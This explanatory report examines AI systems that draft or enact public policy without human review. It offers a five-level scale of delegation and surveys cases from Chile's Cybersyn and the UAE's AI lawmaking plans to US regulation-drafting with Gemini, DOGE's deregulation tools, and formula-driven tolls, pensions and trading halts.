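# Autonomous AI systems that draft and enact public policy without human review

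## What does it mean for an AI system to make policy without human review?

In autonomous AI policy-making, an AI system uses live data to choose, write and enact rules that bind the public, without a person approving each change. As of late 2026, no government appears to let an AI system write and enact general rules, although the United Arab Emirates has announced plans that move in that direction. The components already exist separately. Agencies use software to forecast and to flag issues, language models can draft regulations, and some prices and limits already change by formula. The open questions are about what happens when a government combines these components and removes human review.

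The idea is older than the technology. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer at the agency that was nationalising Chile's industry, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer how to run a national economy on the principles of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and organisms. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes the resulting system, which had a network of telex machines tied to a single mainframe computer, forecasting software that picked out unusual production figures, the beginnings of an economic simulator, and an operations room where officials could see the results and act on them. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct fuel and raw materials, sending some 2,000 messages a day by Beer's estimate. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project. Officials had used Cybersyn's information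 but made the decisions themselves, and Flores came to think the system could do nothing about inflation or the lack of foreign credit. Forty years later the American technology publisher Tim O'Reilly popularised the term "algorithmic regulation" in Beyond Transparency's *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*. He wanted agencies to treat regulations as programmers treat code, with a clear outcome, real-time measurement, algorithms that adjust to new data, and a periodic check on whether the algorithms themselves are right. The critic Evgeny Morozov, in an essay that appears in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, saw this as Beer's cybernetic principle without the socialism. Yeung (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation*, then defined the term by continuous data collection and automatic refinement towards a goal fixed in advance. A policy of this kind, whose settings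 change automatically in response to measurements of its own effects, is a closed-loop policy.

### Six steps, and which of them software can take

A policy is a general rule or setting that a public body applies to many people, such as a speed limit, a tax rate, or a list of vehicles banned from a city centre. Making one takes six steps: measuring conditions, choosing an aim, choosing a means of achieving it (such as a ban or a charge), drafting the text, enacting it, and carrying it out and evaluating the result. Enactment gives the rule or setting legal or practical force. A minister can enact a policy by signing it, and an electronic road sign can enact one by displaying a new speed limit.

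Software is most established at the two ends of this sequence. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) survey machine learning in American government. They describe a financial regulator preparing to process a billion market records a day, and street sensors in Los Angeles that feed a program that controls the traffic signals. They also imagine a future pipeline regulator whose software forecasts a rupture and orders the section shut, with no human step in between.

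Software can choose a measure when officials can list the options beforehand. It scores each option against an objective, the measurable quantity its operators have set it to raise or lower, and selects the one with the best score. Drafting is the step that has changed most since 2017. A language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, can write a draft regulation. An AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions, could also publish the draft. It is hard to establish from outside how much drafting American agencies already hand over to AI. Mondaq's *AI Accountability And Governance In Focus* reports that in October 2025 the nonprofit Democracy Forward Foundation sued four federal bodies, alleging that they had failed to answer requests for records on AI in rulemaking.

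Enacting a policy is technically easy, since a program can post a text or change a number in a database. But only law can give the program the authority to make policy.

Data alone can't settle what a policy should aim for. Air-quality data, for example, can't determine how heavily a commuter's lost hour should count against a child's asthma attack. In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that the aim stays in human hands because machine learning requires officials to program a clear objective. This is a fair description of the systems they considered, but it fits language models badly. A language model accepts vague instructions in ordinary words, and its output settles whatever they leave open. An official who asks for "a sensible rule on diesel traffic" has let the model choose part of the aim, perhaps without noticing.

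### General rules and decisions about one person

Coglianese (2021) lists the ordinary work of an agency as granting licences, issuing payments, adjudicating claims and setting rules. Only rule-setting counts as policy here; the rest consists of decisions about particular people or firms. Coglianese and Lehr make the same distinction, using "adjudicating by algorithm" for individual cases and "regulating by robot" for software that selects the general rule an agency will adopt. The distinction depends on whom a decision applies to, not on how alarming the system sounds. The pipeline shutdown they imagine is adjudication because the order goes to one operator, while the traffic signals in Los Angeles count as regulation because they apply to every driver who reaches them.

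Most existing law on automated decisions covers decisions about individuals. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes two examples that take effect in January 2027. California's regulations cover significant decisions in employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare. Colorado's statute requires that consumers be notified after an adverse decision and lets them ask for a human to reconsider it. Both are designed for decisions about a particular person, whose case can be reopened. When a city lowers the speed limit on every street, there is no individual case for an official to review.

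California's text is still useful because it requires a human reviewer to be able to understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information, and change the result. Reviewing a policy requires the same abilities, and the reviewer must use them before the policy takes effect. Human review therefore means that a person with authority and time examines a proposed change and can refuse it in advance. Handling complaints afterward does not qualify, even if it is done well.

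### Five levels of delegation

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, through the levels of driving automation, to AI agents. For agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

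Scales of this type describe an agent and its user, but a policy binds people who do not use the system and may never have heard of it. For them, it matters more whether an official must approve a change before it takes effect, and how much the system may change. The following scale uses these two criteria. It was developed for this report and has no official standing.

1. The system analyses, and people do the rest.
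2. The system drafts, and a person enacts.
3. The system's change takes effect unless a person objects in time.
4. The system changes settings alone, within limits that people have fixed.
5. The system writes and enacts new rules alone.

At Levels 4 and 5, an AI system makes policy without human review. Level 3 is the borderline case because a reviewer exists, but policy can take effect even if the reviewer does nothing.

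General statements about how autonomous AI has become are a poor guide to where governments stand on this scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* puts two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at its top level. The two works set different thresholds for full autonomy, and neither research system has power over the public.

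### One city at every level

A hypothetical city keeps older diesel vehicles out of its centre on days of high air pollution. The elected council has decided that the aim is to keep people with breathing trouble out of hospital, and that the restriction may be imposed whenever the forecast for fine particles exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air.

At level 1, the software forecasts 58 for tomorrow and estimates what a restriction would achieve. The transport commissioner reads the forecast and decides whether to impose one, on which streets, and for which vehicles.

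At level 2 the software also writes the order, including a map, hours and a list of exemptions. The commissioner signs it or sends it back. She still formally decides everything the council has left open, but she may sign thirty orders in a row without changing a word. The danger then is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

At level 3, the order goes out at four in the afternoon and takes effect at six the next morning unless the duty officer objects by ten at night. This is human review with the default reversed if the officer has the evidence and can stop an order without risking her job. But if she has forty such notices to read that evening, she is not really reviewing them, and the city is in practice operating at level 4. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists much the same problem as an open question at its approver level,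 where users may disengage and their approvals may become meaningless.

At level 4, nobody sees the order before it takes effect. The council has limited the threshold to between 40 and 60, the zone to one of three boundaries, and the vehicles to a fixed list. The software sets the order within those limits every day and adjusts it if hospital admissions don't fall. People chose the aim and the limits, but no person chose today's threshold of 43. A plumber whose van would have been allowed in at 50 has lost a day's work as a result. The Los Angeles signals also operate at this level, with far less at stake in each change.

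At level 5 the council supplies only the aim. The software may abandon vehicle restrictions altogether and enact something no official had listed, such as a charge on deliveries or a ban on wood stoves. It also sets the threshold, the exemptions and the penalties. People can still switch the software off if they took care to keep that ability.

Even the choice of objective may be thinner than it looks. Suppose the city's analysts tell the system to minimise

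*cost = A + w × H*

where *A* is the number of hospital admissions, *H* is the number of hours that residents lose to detours and delays, and *w* is the weight on each lost hour. A proposed restriction would prevent 2 admissions and cost residents 5,000 hours. With *w* at 0.001, the lost hours add 5 to the cost and the avoided admissions subtract 2, so the system leaves the traffic alone. With *w* at 0.0001 the hours add only 0.5, and the system imposes the restriction. The answer flips at *w* = 0.0004, which amounts to saying that one admission is worth 2,500 hours of other people's time. An analyst who leaves *H* out has set *w* to zero, and the system will then accept any amount of delay for the smallest gain in health. The council debated clean air. Whoever typed the weight decided who would pay for it.

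Mistakes also differ in how far a city can undo them. Rollback means returning a policy to its earlier state and undoing, as far as possible, what the change did. The city can lift the restriction in minutes, but making up for the plumber's lost day is harder, and it would need some record of whom it had turned away.

### The case for automation, and the worry

Supporters' first argument is speed. Coglianese and Lehr argue that automated rulemaking and enforcement may be essential for overseeing markets where private firms already trade by algorithm. They imagine a regulator's computers predicting insider trading in milliseconds and halting or reversing the trade. They also expect automation to be more accurate and possibly free of the biases in human judgement. This is an argument for consistency, since the same readings produce the same restriction regardless of who is on duty.

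O'Reilly's chapter in Beyond Transparency also complains that rules outlive their reasons. A former chief information officer of Honolulu told him about a change that was supposedly against the law. The "law" was actually a regulation, which was in turn just a policy that a predecessor had adopted twenty years before. O'Reilly contrasts slow, case-by-case financial enforcement with Google, which rewrites its ranking rules as soon as it detects a new kind of spam. His best example of government by feedback is the central bank, which has a clear target, publishes its measurements and adjusts when it misses. This example only partly supports his argument, because a committee of named people votes on each change to the interest rate. It shows the value of measuring outcomes but offers little evidence on whether the committee could be removed.

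Coglianese and Lehr themselves acknowledge the central worry that robotic rulemaking implies some loss of control over self-government. Morozov, excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*, calls the result "politics without politics", in which designers treat disagreement as a shortage of data, though much of it comes from real conflicts of interest. The plumber and the asthmatic child's parents could agree on every sensor reading and still want different thresholds. In *Algorithmic regulation*, Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) report a related fear among critics of public-sector systems, that opacity combined with an air of objectivity can shift political power without anyone appearing to exercise it.

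The disagreement is about what counts as answering for a rule. Coglianese and Lehr concede that machine learning cannot by itself show that regulating something in a certain way causes a harm to fall, but they hold that officials may still justify the rule by showing that it optimises a well-constructed objective. In the plumber's case, the city would explain that a threshold of 43 minimised its cost formula. A supporter of automation can fairly reply that the old threshold of 50 may have had no better justification, and that the official who chose it may have retired long ago. But 50 stayed in place long enough for people to argue about it and question the council at its next meeting, while the system may replace 43 by tomorrow, before anyone has asked why it was chosen.

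## How close has any government come?

Governments have so far reached level 2 for general rules, where software drafts a text and an official enacts it. The clearest case is the United States Department of Transportation, which plans to draft regulations with Google's language model Gemini and, according to one employee, has already drafted one with AI. The United Arab Emirates has announced something that sounds much more autonomous, and Albania has given a chatbot the title of minister. Neither country appears to have let an AI system enact a rule.

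### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirati government has one programme for writing laws and another for daily administration. The legislative programme came first, and Mondaq reports that a Cabinet decision of 14 April 2025 gave it formal status and created a federal office to oversee it. In January 2026 the government launched a white paper on the subject at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Cabinet's secretariat had developed it with Presight, an Emirati AI company, and the consultancy PwC. The official release, UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), describes the main component as a "digital twin" of the law, a live digital copy of the country's legislation linked to public services, enforcement and the courts. It would monitor changes as they happen, simulate their effect on the economy and society, and propose amendments.

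*UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains how a law would move through the system. Software first searches the machine-readable body of law for gaps, conflicts and repetition. It then helps draft new text within parameters people have set, and people review the draft. Once the law is in force, the software tracks its effects against defined metrics, and policymakers use the results to decide whether to issue guidance or adjust the text. Software would do much of the measuring, drafting and evaluating, but people would still choose the aims and enact the law. This is close to a closed-loop policy, except that a person decides whether the measured effects lead to an amendment.

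Under the white paper's governance framework, AI assists legislators, and people make the decisions at every critical point. The protection this gives depends on which points count as critical. Creating a new criminal offence surely would, but a "local adjustment" to an existing regulation, which Pinsent Masons mention as one possible response to the monitoring data, might not. Officials would be most tempted to let the software act alone on small adjustments like these.

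The system isn't running yet. In November 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said it was still in development, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). She hopes to open it to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists next year, and said that specialists would review its drafts. She also expects it to shorten the process of issuing legislation by up to 70%. That target is in tension with one of the white paper's principles, which puts coherence and clarity in legislation above speed. A 70% cut would shorten a ten-month process to three months, including the specialists' review.

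The administrative programme began in April 2026, and its language was quite different. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making". He also said that AI models could already run a series of actions "without human intervention", and that they would evaluate results and make improvements in real time. In the same speech, he gave AI the more modest role of a partner that would support decisions.

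Taken literally, the two programmes conflict. In the white paper, a person decides at every critical point, while in the April announcement, agents decide and act by themselves across half of the government. The two may be compatible, because the white paper is about legislation and the April target is mostly about services. An agent that renews a trade licence without an official does not change any rules. Later official wording fits this reading. By September, the UAE Government (2026) was describing agents that "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks" and promising human support for users when they need it.

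But this reading leaves out the many settings between a law and a single case. Suppose a tax authority audits every firm with a risk score above 80, and an agent meant to improve results in real time lowers the cut-off to 70. Thousands more firms now face an audit, although no law has changed and no legislator has reviewed the decision. The cut-off is a policy because it applies to every firm, and changing it without approval would put the agent at level 4. The April announcement covers government "policies, processes, and procedures" in one phrase, so it doesn't settle whether agents may change such settings.

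The programme also gives officials a reason to choose automation when in doubt. The prime minister said the government would judge ministers and directors general over the two years on their ability to adopt the new system and how quickly they implemented it. A minister who insists that a person check each change may be following the white paper and still get a worse assessment.

The systems the government has actually launched are much tamer than the announcement. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported on the first four agents in May 2026:

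- The tax agent helps auditors to verify and review data.
- The procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services.
- The "customer happiness" agent finds information for service staff.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians to solve problems.

None of them makes policy. The Cabinet's own AI adviser, which ministers approved in September, is closer to this report's subject. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that it consists of 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation, estimate their impact, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. They also check whether ministries have carried out the Cabinet's decisions. This is level 1, though at the top of government, where a recommendation can have considerable influence.

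The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, the department closest to policymaking, plans to convert 75% of its operations, services and specialised functions to AI agents, according to Zawya, a business news site. The target for the government as a whole is 50%. The ministry's aims include cutting the time that policies and legislation take. Its minister, Mohammad Al Gergawi, says that AI agents make people more capable and do not replace them.

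On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a full strategy for AI agents and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run them. The state news agency WAM (2026) lists the targets. Agents are to support 50% of government operations, services and procedures, and 80,000 federal employees are to receive training. At least 90% of the agent systems should run on secure government infrastructure. The time to carry out operations and develop strategies should fall by at least half, and the quality and accuracy of government output should improve by 90%, though this last figure means little because WAM gives no baseline. None of the targets sets a minimum for how much of the agents' work a person must check.

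FedAI could make supervision easier, because all agents would pass through a single access point where the government could log their actions or shut them off. But whoever supervises the agents will answer to the body that set the targets. The country's new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, announced in June, reports directly to the Cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The next large launch is also a system that delivers services rather than making rules. It is Mira, an assistant through which people will request government services in their own words from March 2027.

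### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government made the boldest claim about a single system. In September 2025, a presidential decree named Diella, an AI chatbot, as a minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that it would make public tenders "100 percent" free of corruption, according to the Austrian outlet Kosmo. Rama retained political responsibility.

Diella began at the beginning of 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal for public services, and that is still the only function for which there is good evidence. Its developers worked with Microsoft and OpenAI, and later gave it an animated face modelled on the actress Anila Bisha. Bisha is now suing the government, saying she agreed to the use of her face and voice only for the portal. The government rejects her claim.

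Even in its promised role, Diella would not have made policy. It would have decided which firms won tenders, while people still set the general rules on who may bid and how officials score the bids. If Diella had chosen those scoring rules itself, it would have moved onto the scale of delegation, but nobody has shown that it picked the winner of even one tender.

The case of Diella, Albania's AI minister, is useful mainly as evidence about who controls such a system. The state agency AKSHI runs Diella and reports directly to the prime minister, Edi Rama. In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. The prosecutors accuse them of steering contracts to companies close to them and using threats to drive out competitors. The allegations concern the two officials' own conduct and don't show that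 anyone manipulated Diella. But they weaken Rama's argument, which treated corruption as a weakness of the person who awards the contract. Denisa Kele, who teaches information technology in Tirana, said that if the people who programmed the minister are themselves under suspicion, the minister could become a well-disguised tool for abuse. Rama answered calls for his resignation by citing the money and waiting time that AKSHI had saved citizens.

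The opposition Democratic Party also went to court, arguing that only real people may hold government office and that an algorithm can't be accountable to citizens.

### Drafting rules in the United States

The American programmes get much closer to the text of the law. In December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, revealed the plan in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six employees. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a rule it intends to make or change. One employee recalled that it seemed to be missing the regulatory text itself, the words that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations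 and bind people. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing a regulation, and one employee came away thinking that the staff's job would be to proofread.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said that getting the draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes, which would leave nearly the whole month for people to check it. But according to notes of the meeting, he also told colleagues that they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one, and that "we're flooding the zone". If the department produces many more drafts, its staff will have less time to check each one. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump's return to office.

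Staff still choose the topic and edit the draft, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that examines important rules, reviews it. The department then normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule under an official's authority. Someone can refuse the rule at each step before it takes effect, so the plan belongs at level 2. The department's programme may be smaller than its lawyers suggested. Zerzan called the department "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules", but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted its claim to lead a wider federal effort, and one thought it was largely marketing.

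No agency appears to have identified any published rule as AI-drafted. The nearest known case is a Federal Aviation Administration rule that the Department of Transportation had drafted with AI but not yet published in January 2026, according to an employee interviewed by ProPublica. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling writes that American agencies are now using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings. Since readers can't reliably detect AI-written text, an AI-drafted rule could already be in force without anyone outside the agency knowing. Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking but insists that people must make the policy decisions. She doubts that current law can ensure this while agencies don't disclose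 their use of AI. Newhouse reports similar worries in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), including that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

A second American effort used AI to remove rules. In July 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit associated with Elon Musk, planned to run about 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool and mark roughly half for elimination. The Washington Post reported this from an internal presentation, which Public Citizen's *WaPo* excerpts. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* describes the presentation's claim that agencies using the tool could complete their own lists in less than four weeks. The presentation also claimed that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already used the tool to write all of its deregulations and that the Department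 of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had used it for decisions on 1,083 sections. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that their department had recently used it.

Later documents describe how the process was supposed to work at HUD. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* covers a presentation on a tool called SweetREX. Democracy Forward, the nonprofit that sued federal bodies for records on AI in rulemaking, obtained the presentation. SweetREX would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers would then review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. DOGE told HUD that its policy teams would stay in control at every step and that the tool would free them for more valuable work.

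Formally this is level 2 again, but the instructions to staff made elimination "the default case". An employee who disagreed had to say so in a spreadsheet and give a reason, while one who agreed could leave the columns blank. This resembles level 3, although the office still formally decides everything. An employee's silence alone could not repeal a housing rule, but it would move the rule one step closer to repeal, and a tired or frightened employee would find silence easier than objecting. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that the records don't show whether HUD changed any rule because of SweetREX, and HUD's inventory of its AI uses doesn't list the tool.

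Virginia has tried something similar on a smaller scale. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered an AI review of the state's regulations and guidance documents, using software from the start-up Vulcan Technologies. The software compares regulations with the statutes behind them and flags contradictions, duplication and wording that could be shorter. Agencies still decide whether to amend anything. Checking a regulation against its statute is a narrower task than judging whether the regulation is worth having, and an official can verify the result by comparing the two texts.

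### Sorting the public's comments

The most common use of AI in rulemaking may be managing public comments rather than drafting rules. An agency that proposes a rule can receive tens of thousands of comments, which someone has to review. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, excerpts a report that several American agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, are using or testing AI to manage these comments. At the Department of Transportation, Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury credits AI with speeding up rulemaking by helping staff digest comments on complex rules, according to Smith (2026), in *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*.

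The British government built a tool called Consult, which sorts free-text answers to public consultations into themes. In 2025 officials used it on more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the water industry in England and Wales. The government says that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

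This is a real saving, and the government deserves credit for reporting the human hours along with the machine's. The experts spent 22 hours on 50,000 responses, or about 1.6 seconds each, so they must have checked the themes and a sample of the sorting, and can't have read everything people wrote. That may be adequate for learning that many respondents object to sewage in rivers. It is less suited to finding the one engineer who has noticed that a proposed standard would damage a certain type of pump, because her comment may not fit any common theme.

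DOGE's estimates for SweetREX leave even less time for reading. In its presentation, DOGE estimated that analyzing and reviewing more than 100,000 comments would take 2.4 hours with the tool, compared with about 36 hours for the existing human process. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the process had often taken weeks, even for rules the department was hurrying to issue. If so, DOGE overstated the speed of human review and knew little about the process its tool was replacing.

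Comment-sorting stays at level 1 however fast it gets, because the people who receive the summary still make the decision. But it affects the quality of human review at every higher level. The official who signs a rule may know the public's objections only through the software's summary, and if her agency also drafted the rule with AI, she is using one model's output to judge another's. Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at the Department of Transportation, has imagined going further, telling a conference that people would eventually fall back to monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions".

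### The programmes compared

A programme can be more autonomous in practice than it is formally. One American case illustrates this, although it concerned grants and not rules. In 2025 two DOGE employees pasted descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), they adopted its answers wholesale as grounds for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. ChatGPT had flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. The employees could have rejected any of the answers, and the cancellations were officially their decisions, which a federal court held against the government in May 2026. But people who approve a system's answers without examining them aren't carrying out human review, even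 if they have the authority to refuse.

The programmes that draft rules have no comparable record, so the table gives the level at which each is officially supposed to work. "Outside the scale" means the system neither makes policy nor helps anyone make it.

| System | Status in late 2026 | Steps automated | Who enacts | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE digital twin of the law | In development; wider access planned for 2027 | Measuring, proposing amendments, drafting, evaluating | Human lawmakers | 2, as planned |
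| UAE plan for AI agents in 50% of government | Strategy approved; deployment at an early stage | Carrying out services; possibly changing operational settings | Unclear for operational settings | Unclear; 4 if agents may change settings alone |
| First four UAE agents | Launched May 2026 | Support for tax audits, procurement, customer service and IT | No policy to enact | Outside the scale |
| UAE Cabinet AI adviser | Approved September 2026 | Analysing policies, estimating impact, recommending | The Cabinet | 1 |
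| Diella, Albania | Known use is as a portal assistant; tender role promised | Helping users of public services | No policy to enact | Outside the scale |
| Gemini at the US Department of Transportation | One AI-drafted rule reported, unpublished in January 2026 | Drafting | Department officials, after White House review | 2 |
| DOGE deregulation tools, including SweetREX | Some agency use reported in 2025; effect on rules unknown | Analysing rules, recommending deletions, drafting, sorting comments | Agency officials | 2, with deletion as the default at HUD |
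| Vulcan, Virginia | Review ordered July 2025 | Comparing regulations with statutes, suggesting shorter wording | State agencies | 1, or 2 where it supplies the wording |
| Consult, Britain | Used on a national review in 2025 | Sorting consultation responses | Ministers and Parliament | 1 |

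## Which policies already adjust themselves, and when does that work?

The drafting programmes in America and the Emirates leave enactment to people, but some much simpler systems enact changes automatically. Pensions, road tolls and stock markets have settings that change by formula without anyone approving each change, which puts them at level 4. Most of these systems need only arithmetic, and none needs a language model. They offer the best available evidence on when a government can let a policy adjust itself.

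### Benefits and tax thresholds

Indexation ties an amount of money set in law to a measure of prices or wages, so the amount keeps its value without a new vote. American Social Security pensions work this way. Each autumn the government averages a consumer price index over July, August and September and compares it with the average for the same months of the last year that produced an increase. If the average has risen from 300 to 308.4, benefits rise by 2.8% in January. If prices have fallen, benefits stay the same.

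Social Security benefits rose 2.8% for 2026. The increase went to 75 million people and added about $56 a month to the average retirement benefit, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 2.8 Percent Benefit Increase for 2026* (2025). No official chose the figure, but the formula still depends on people. Fortune (2025) reported that a government shutdown had delayed the announcement.

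The first version of the formula, which Congress passed in 1972, mistakenly counted inflation twice for workers who had not yet retired, once through their rising wages and again through the benefit schedule. With high inflation, some future pensions would have outgrown the wages they replaced. Congress had time to correct the formula in 1977 because the error built up slowly and actuaries could find it in the published law. Even so, people who retired just after the correction received less than slightly older retirees, and they campaigned about it for years.

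Tax thresholds often rise with prices too, so that a pay rise that only matches inflation doesn't push anyone into a higher bracket. British law raises the tax-free personal allowance with prices unless Parliament decides otherwise, but Parliament has kept it at £12,570 since 2021. The freeze brings in more tax each year without any increase in rates. The automatic rule would have protected taxpayers from this change, which few of them notice.

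Indexation adjusts pensions according to prices across the economy, not the effects of the pensions themselves, so it is not a closed-loop policy. It is unusually safe because it barely influences those prices and so can't set off a self-reinforcing spiral.

### Tolls on Interstate 66

Virginia's tolls do respond to their own effects. Interstate 66 carries commuters from the suburbs into Washington. Until December 2017, the stretch inside the Beltway, the capital's ring road, was reserved for car pools at peak times. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Investigating the impacts of I-66 Inner Beltway dynamic tolling system* (2021) describes this restriction as an attempt to relieve congestion. That December, the Virginia Department of Transportation (VDOT) began admitting solo drivers for a toll.

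On some express lanes, software compares the speed of traffic with a federal minimum of 45 mph. When traffic slows, the software raises the toll, some drivers stay away, and the remaining traffic speeds up. When the road clears, the toll drops. The toll changes every six minutes and has no upper limit, according to Planetizen's *As Tolls Increase, Vehicle Trips Decrease on Dynamically Priced Express Lanes* (2020).

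On the first morning the toll climbed from $4.50 at 5:36 to $34.50 at 8:36, and the next day it reached $40. HeraldNet's *I-66 express lanes debut with $34.50 toll, among highest in US* quotes a driver who thought he had misread his $17.25 charge and worried about people on low wages. Others complained online under the hashtag #highwayrobbery.

Few people paid those prices. Virginia's transportation secretary, Aubrey Layne, said that each peak had lasted a single six-minute interval and that no more than 28 drivers had paid $40, according to WGBH's *How much would you pay to avoid traffic jams on your daily* (2017). The average round-trip toll on the first day was $14.50, below the $17 officials had predicted, and VDOT's *66 Express Lanes Inside the Beltway Toll Day One Analysis* reports faster commutes than a year earlier. Layne added that nobody had to pay, since a driver could bring a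 passenger. But the toll formula doesn't account for what drivers can afford, and the road has no free lanes for people driving alone, so a nurse who starts work at eight and has nobody to ride with has less choice than he implied.

The I-66 tolls also failed for a time to keep traffic at their target of 45 mph, and by June 2018 peak speeds had fallen to 35 mph. Dawid (2018) reported in *Capitalism at Work on an Interstate Highway* that changes to the algorithm were having limited success. Five months earlier, in *Dynamic Tolling Done Right*, Dawid (2018) had blamed a price cap for the same failure in Seattle's I-405 toll lanes, but I-66 had no cap.

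A separate set of express lanes opened outside the Beltway in 2022. They run for 22.5 miles under a toll concession, and car pools of three or more travel free, according to VDOT's *Public-Private Transportation Act Projects* (2025). The target is an average speed of 55 mph, and prices could change every 30 minutes when the lanes opened, according to Ionescu's *Meet Virginia's Newest Variable Toll Lanes* (2022).

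Drivers still complain. In October 2026 a woman said that a round trip on I-66 had cost her more than $100 (Potomac Local News, *Woman says I-66 express lanes cost her more than $100 round trip*, 2026). The state defends the system by pointing out that 55% of users inside the Beltway pay nothing, and it wants to put more toll revenue into public transport (Virginia Mercury, *Virginia eyes toll revenue for transit as express lane debate grows*, 2026). Nine years of complaints haven't ended the tolls, perhaps because drivers can see the price before they enter and know which department to blame.

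Colorado adjusts its express lane tolls more slowly than Virginia. Staff review a year of traffic data and recommend new rates. CDOT, the state's transport department, reports that every express lane met the state's performance test in the year to March 2026. That test includes keeping average speeds above 45 mph. The speed standard alone therefore can't justify removing human review, although Virginia's roads are different and it may still need its algorithm.

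### Trading halts

A stock market can fall faster than officials can meet. After the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23% in a day, American exchanges adopted automatic trading halts. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

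The 7% trigger halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. The automatic halt gives people 15 minutes to read the news and look for buyers, and leaves them to set prices and judge whether the sellers are right.

China tried the same idea with different thresholds and gave it up within a week. From 4 January 2016, a fall of 5% paused the market for 15 minutes and a fall of 7% closed it for the day. The market closed early on the first day, and again on 7 January after less than half an hour of trading. The two triggers were so close together that after the first pause investors had a strong reason to sell before the second, so the rule helped to cause the falls it was supposed to calm. The regulator was able to suspend it on the night of 7 January, and trading went back to normal rules the next morning.

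### The Taylor rule, which central bankers consult but don't obey

Interest rates look like a good candidate for the same treatment. Central banks, O'Reilly's model of government by feedback, even have a well-known formula. The American economist John Taylor published it in 1993:

*i = π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y + 2*

Here *i* is the central bank's interest rate and *π* is inflation, both in per cent. The output gap, *y*, is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds what it can sustain. The first 2 is the inflation target. The last 2 is the neutral real rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy.

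If inflation is 4% and output is 1% above its sustainable level, the rule sets the interest rate at 4 + 1 + 0.5 + 2, or 7.5%. Each extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the interest rate, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation, and spending should slow.

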